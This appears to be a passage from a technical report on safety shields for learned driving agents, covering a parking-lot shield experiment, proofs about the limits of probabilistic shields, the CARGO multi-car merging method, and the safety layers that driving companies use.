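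Cano Córdoba considers excessive caution one of the main obstacles to such shields, and questions in the thesis whether shields that plan for every worst case are viable at all. Because that caution limits progress, Cano Córdoba loosens the guarantee and turns to shields that tolerate a small probability of harm.

### A parking lot with pedestrians

The looser shield protected a learned agent that steers a car through a parking lot. The shield allows an action if the car's chance of avoiding a collision afterwards is at least a fixed fraction of the best chance available at that moment. It calculates these chances using a model of the car fitted to a detailed simulation and a model of a pedestrian who moves at random.

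Cano Córdoba compared this shield with an automatic emergency brake that reacts to the time to collision. Each system controlled the car in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, for 20 seconds at a time. The table gives the averages.

| | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
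| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |

The shield made the ride smoother by reacting earlier and braking more gently, while the car kept about the same distance from people. With both systems active, the car needed the emergency brake less than half as often, but it braked more overall and made the least progress. The differences in progress are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 5 metres in distance to the goal.

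The thesis does not report how many collisions occurred and includes no runs without a safety system. The experiment therefore supports a claim about comfort but cannot show how much safer the shield made the car.

The shield handles each pedestrian separately and then permits only actions that are safe with respect to all of them. There may be no such action, for example if the car would have to brake for one person and accelerate away from another. RSS avoids this conflict by the way it defines proper responses. The parking shield has no such guarantee, but the problem did not occur in the experiments, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds.

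### When an envelope allows some risk

Shields that tolerate a small risk at each decision can allow a dangerous trip even when every decision passes the test, because the risks accumulate. If the fixed fraction is 0.99, one decision can give up at most 1 per cent of the best available chance of avoiding a collision. After 40 such decisions in a row, an agent may have only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 per cent, of that chance left.

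Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can fully solve this problem by watching what the agent does. In a simple version of their example, a car reaches junction A or junction B with equal probability. At each junction, it can take a safe action or one that always leads to a crash. The total risk of a crash must not exceed 50 per cent. An agent that takes the unsafe action at only one junction, whether A or B, stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it at both always crashes.

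When a car at A requests the bad action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at B. If it permits the action at both junctions, it may allow an agent that is certain to crash. If it forbids the action at either, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. A shield for probabilistic safety must therefore be either unsafe for some agents or stricter than necessary for others. The strict game-based envelopes avoid this problem by forbidding every action that could lead to a collision within the assumed limits.

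Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by requiring the agent to divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next situations before each step. In the example, the agent would have to assign the whole allowance to A and none to B before it knew which it would reach, and the shield could then enforce that plan.

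Their shield also does not need exact probabilities. It estimates a range for each one from recorded or simulated data and assumes an opponent always picks the worst value in the range. With more data, the ranges shrink and the shield permits more actions. This resembles the worst-case games behind the other envelopes, except that the opponent chooses probabilities instead of movements. The guarantee holds with high confidence if the data come from the conditions in which the agent will operate. Data on how people behave around human drivers may not meet that condition.

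### Merging in dense traffic

Merging onto a busy motorway is difficult for a shielded agent because it may have to enter a gap that is safe only if another driver makes room. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combined a shield with a training method that limits expected safety costs. The agents collided less often than those trained with other methods, but the study still reports some collisions, which it attributes to its demanding simulation. It suggests adding collision constraints to the software that plans the exact path. The shield checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can allow an action that leaves no safe option later, which a proved envelope has to exclude.

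*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses no shield when the cars drive. It trains several automated cars together and builds responsibility into the training. For each possible action of a car, a model generates eight ways the others might respond, and the method considers the worst outcome. If the action is riskier than what a more cautious policy would have done, the method holds the car responsible for the added risk. The training then applies the strongest corrections to the cars with the most responsibility.

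In CARGO, responsibility is a matter of degree and depends on a learned prediction, so a car can be partly responsible for a risk even if it has kept every prescribed distance. Under RSS, by contrast, a driver is responsible only after breaking a rule.

The experiments compared CARGO with seven other methods, using 300 simulated merges at each level of traffic. A merge was successful if all the cars on the ramp joined the motorway and no car crashed. The table compares CARGO with the best of the other methods on each measure.

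| Traffic | Crashes, CARGO | Crashes, best other | Successful merges, CARGO | Successful merges, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.0% | 2.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Medium | 2.7% | 5.7% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| Dense | 4.7% | 10.7% | 31.0% | 18.7% |

In light traffic, the difference in crashes (6 against 7) may be due to chance. The difference in dense traffic (14 against 32) is more convincing. But even CARGO crashed in about one of every 21 tests in dense traffic, and in another 64 per cent at least one car failed to merge, though none crashed. "Dense" means only eight to ten vehicles on about half a kilometre of road.

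Assigning responsibility to individual cars improved the results. When Teng and colleagues instead spread the corrections equally over all cars, crashes in dense traffic rose from 4.7 to 6.7 per cent, successful merges fell from 31 to 13 per cent, and average speed dropped from 22 to 14 metres per second. Cars that had caused little risk apparently became too cautious. An envelope that requires the same caution from every car may have a similar effect.

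CARGO cannot guarantee safety in any single case because nothing checks an action before the car carries it out. A developer could in principle add an RSS shield to the trained cars, but the lane-change experiment suggests that the cars would then complete even fewer merges.

### How obedient the simulated people were

All these results depend on how the simulated people behaved. In the lane-change experiment, the other vehicles followed the paths of real drivers, including any careless manoeuvres. But they could not react to the agent, so they neither made room for it nor took advantage of its caution.

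The CARGO experiments simulated human drivers with two standard traffic models, one for following distance and one for lane changes, and randomly varied acceleration and steering by 5 per cent. The lane-change model is designed to limit how much a lane change makes other drivers brake. Real drivers are less considerate and, as the American motorway recordings showed, often cut in with too little room. They also sometimes look at their phones or brake for no reason, which the simulated drivers do not.

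Unlike real people, the pedestrians in the shield's parking-lot model chose a new direction at random at every step. Over many steps, such movements largely cancel out, so a person who keeps walking toward the car's path can get there much sooner than the model predicts. The thesis acknowledges that pedestrians with some momentum would be more realistic, but argues that the error is small at walking speeds.

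Only the child in the grid world pursued the robot, and that child could move just one square at a time. None of these experiments included people who step out in front of a shielded car because they have learned that it will always stop. To find out whether a learned agent could cope with such people, researchers would have to let the simulated people learn too, or test the agent among real people.

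Krasowski, Wang and Althoff suggest a more modest check: testing whether the assumed bounds cover recorded movements. This can reveal a bound that is too low. However, the lane-change results show that raising the bounds enlarges the areas the agent must avoid, and the agent already missed at least one goal in eight.

### Safety layers around current driving models

Several companies that use learned driving models describe an arrangement like the one from 2016. Waymo said in December 2025 that a separate layer in its cars verifies the paths its learned model generates. In January 2026, NVIDIA said that its system for a new Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end model, which maps sensor data directly to a driving path, alongside a conventional driving system that acts as a safety guardrail. Mobileye says it applies RSS to its driving policy.

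Such models produce a complete path, so masking individual actions in advance would be impractical. Checking the finished path and replacing it if necessary is the natural method, and the easiest to add to an already trained model. The lane-change experiment suggests that a model performs no worse when the check is added after training than when it is trained with the check in place.

These are company statements, and they came without figures on how often the safety layer overrides the model or how many crashes it prevents. So outsiders cannot tell whether the learned model drives safely by itself or, like the agents in the lane-change experiment, depends on its shield. A developer could find out in simulation by switching the layer off and counting collisions.
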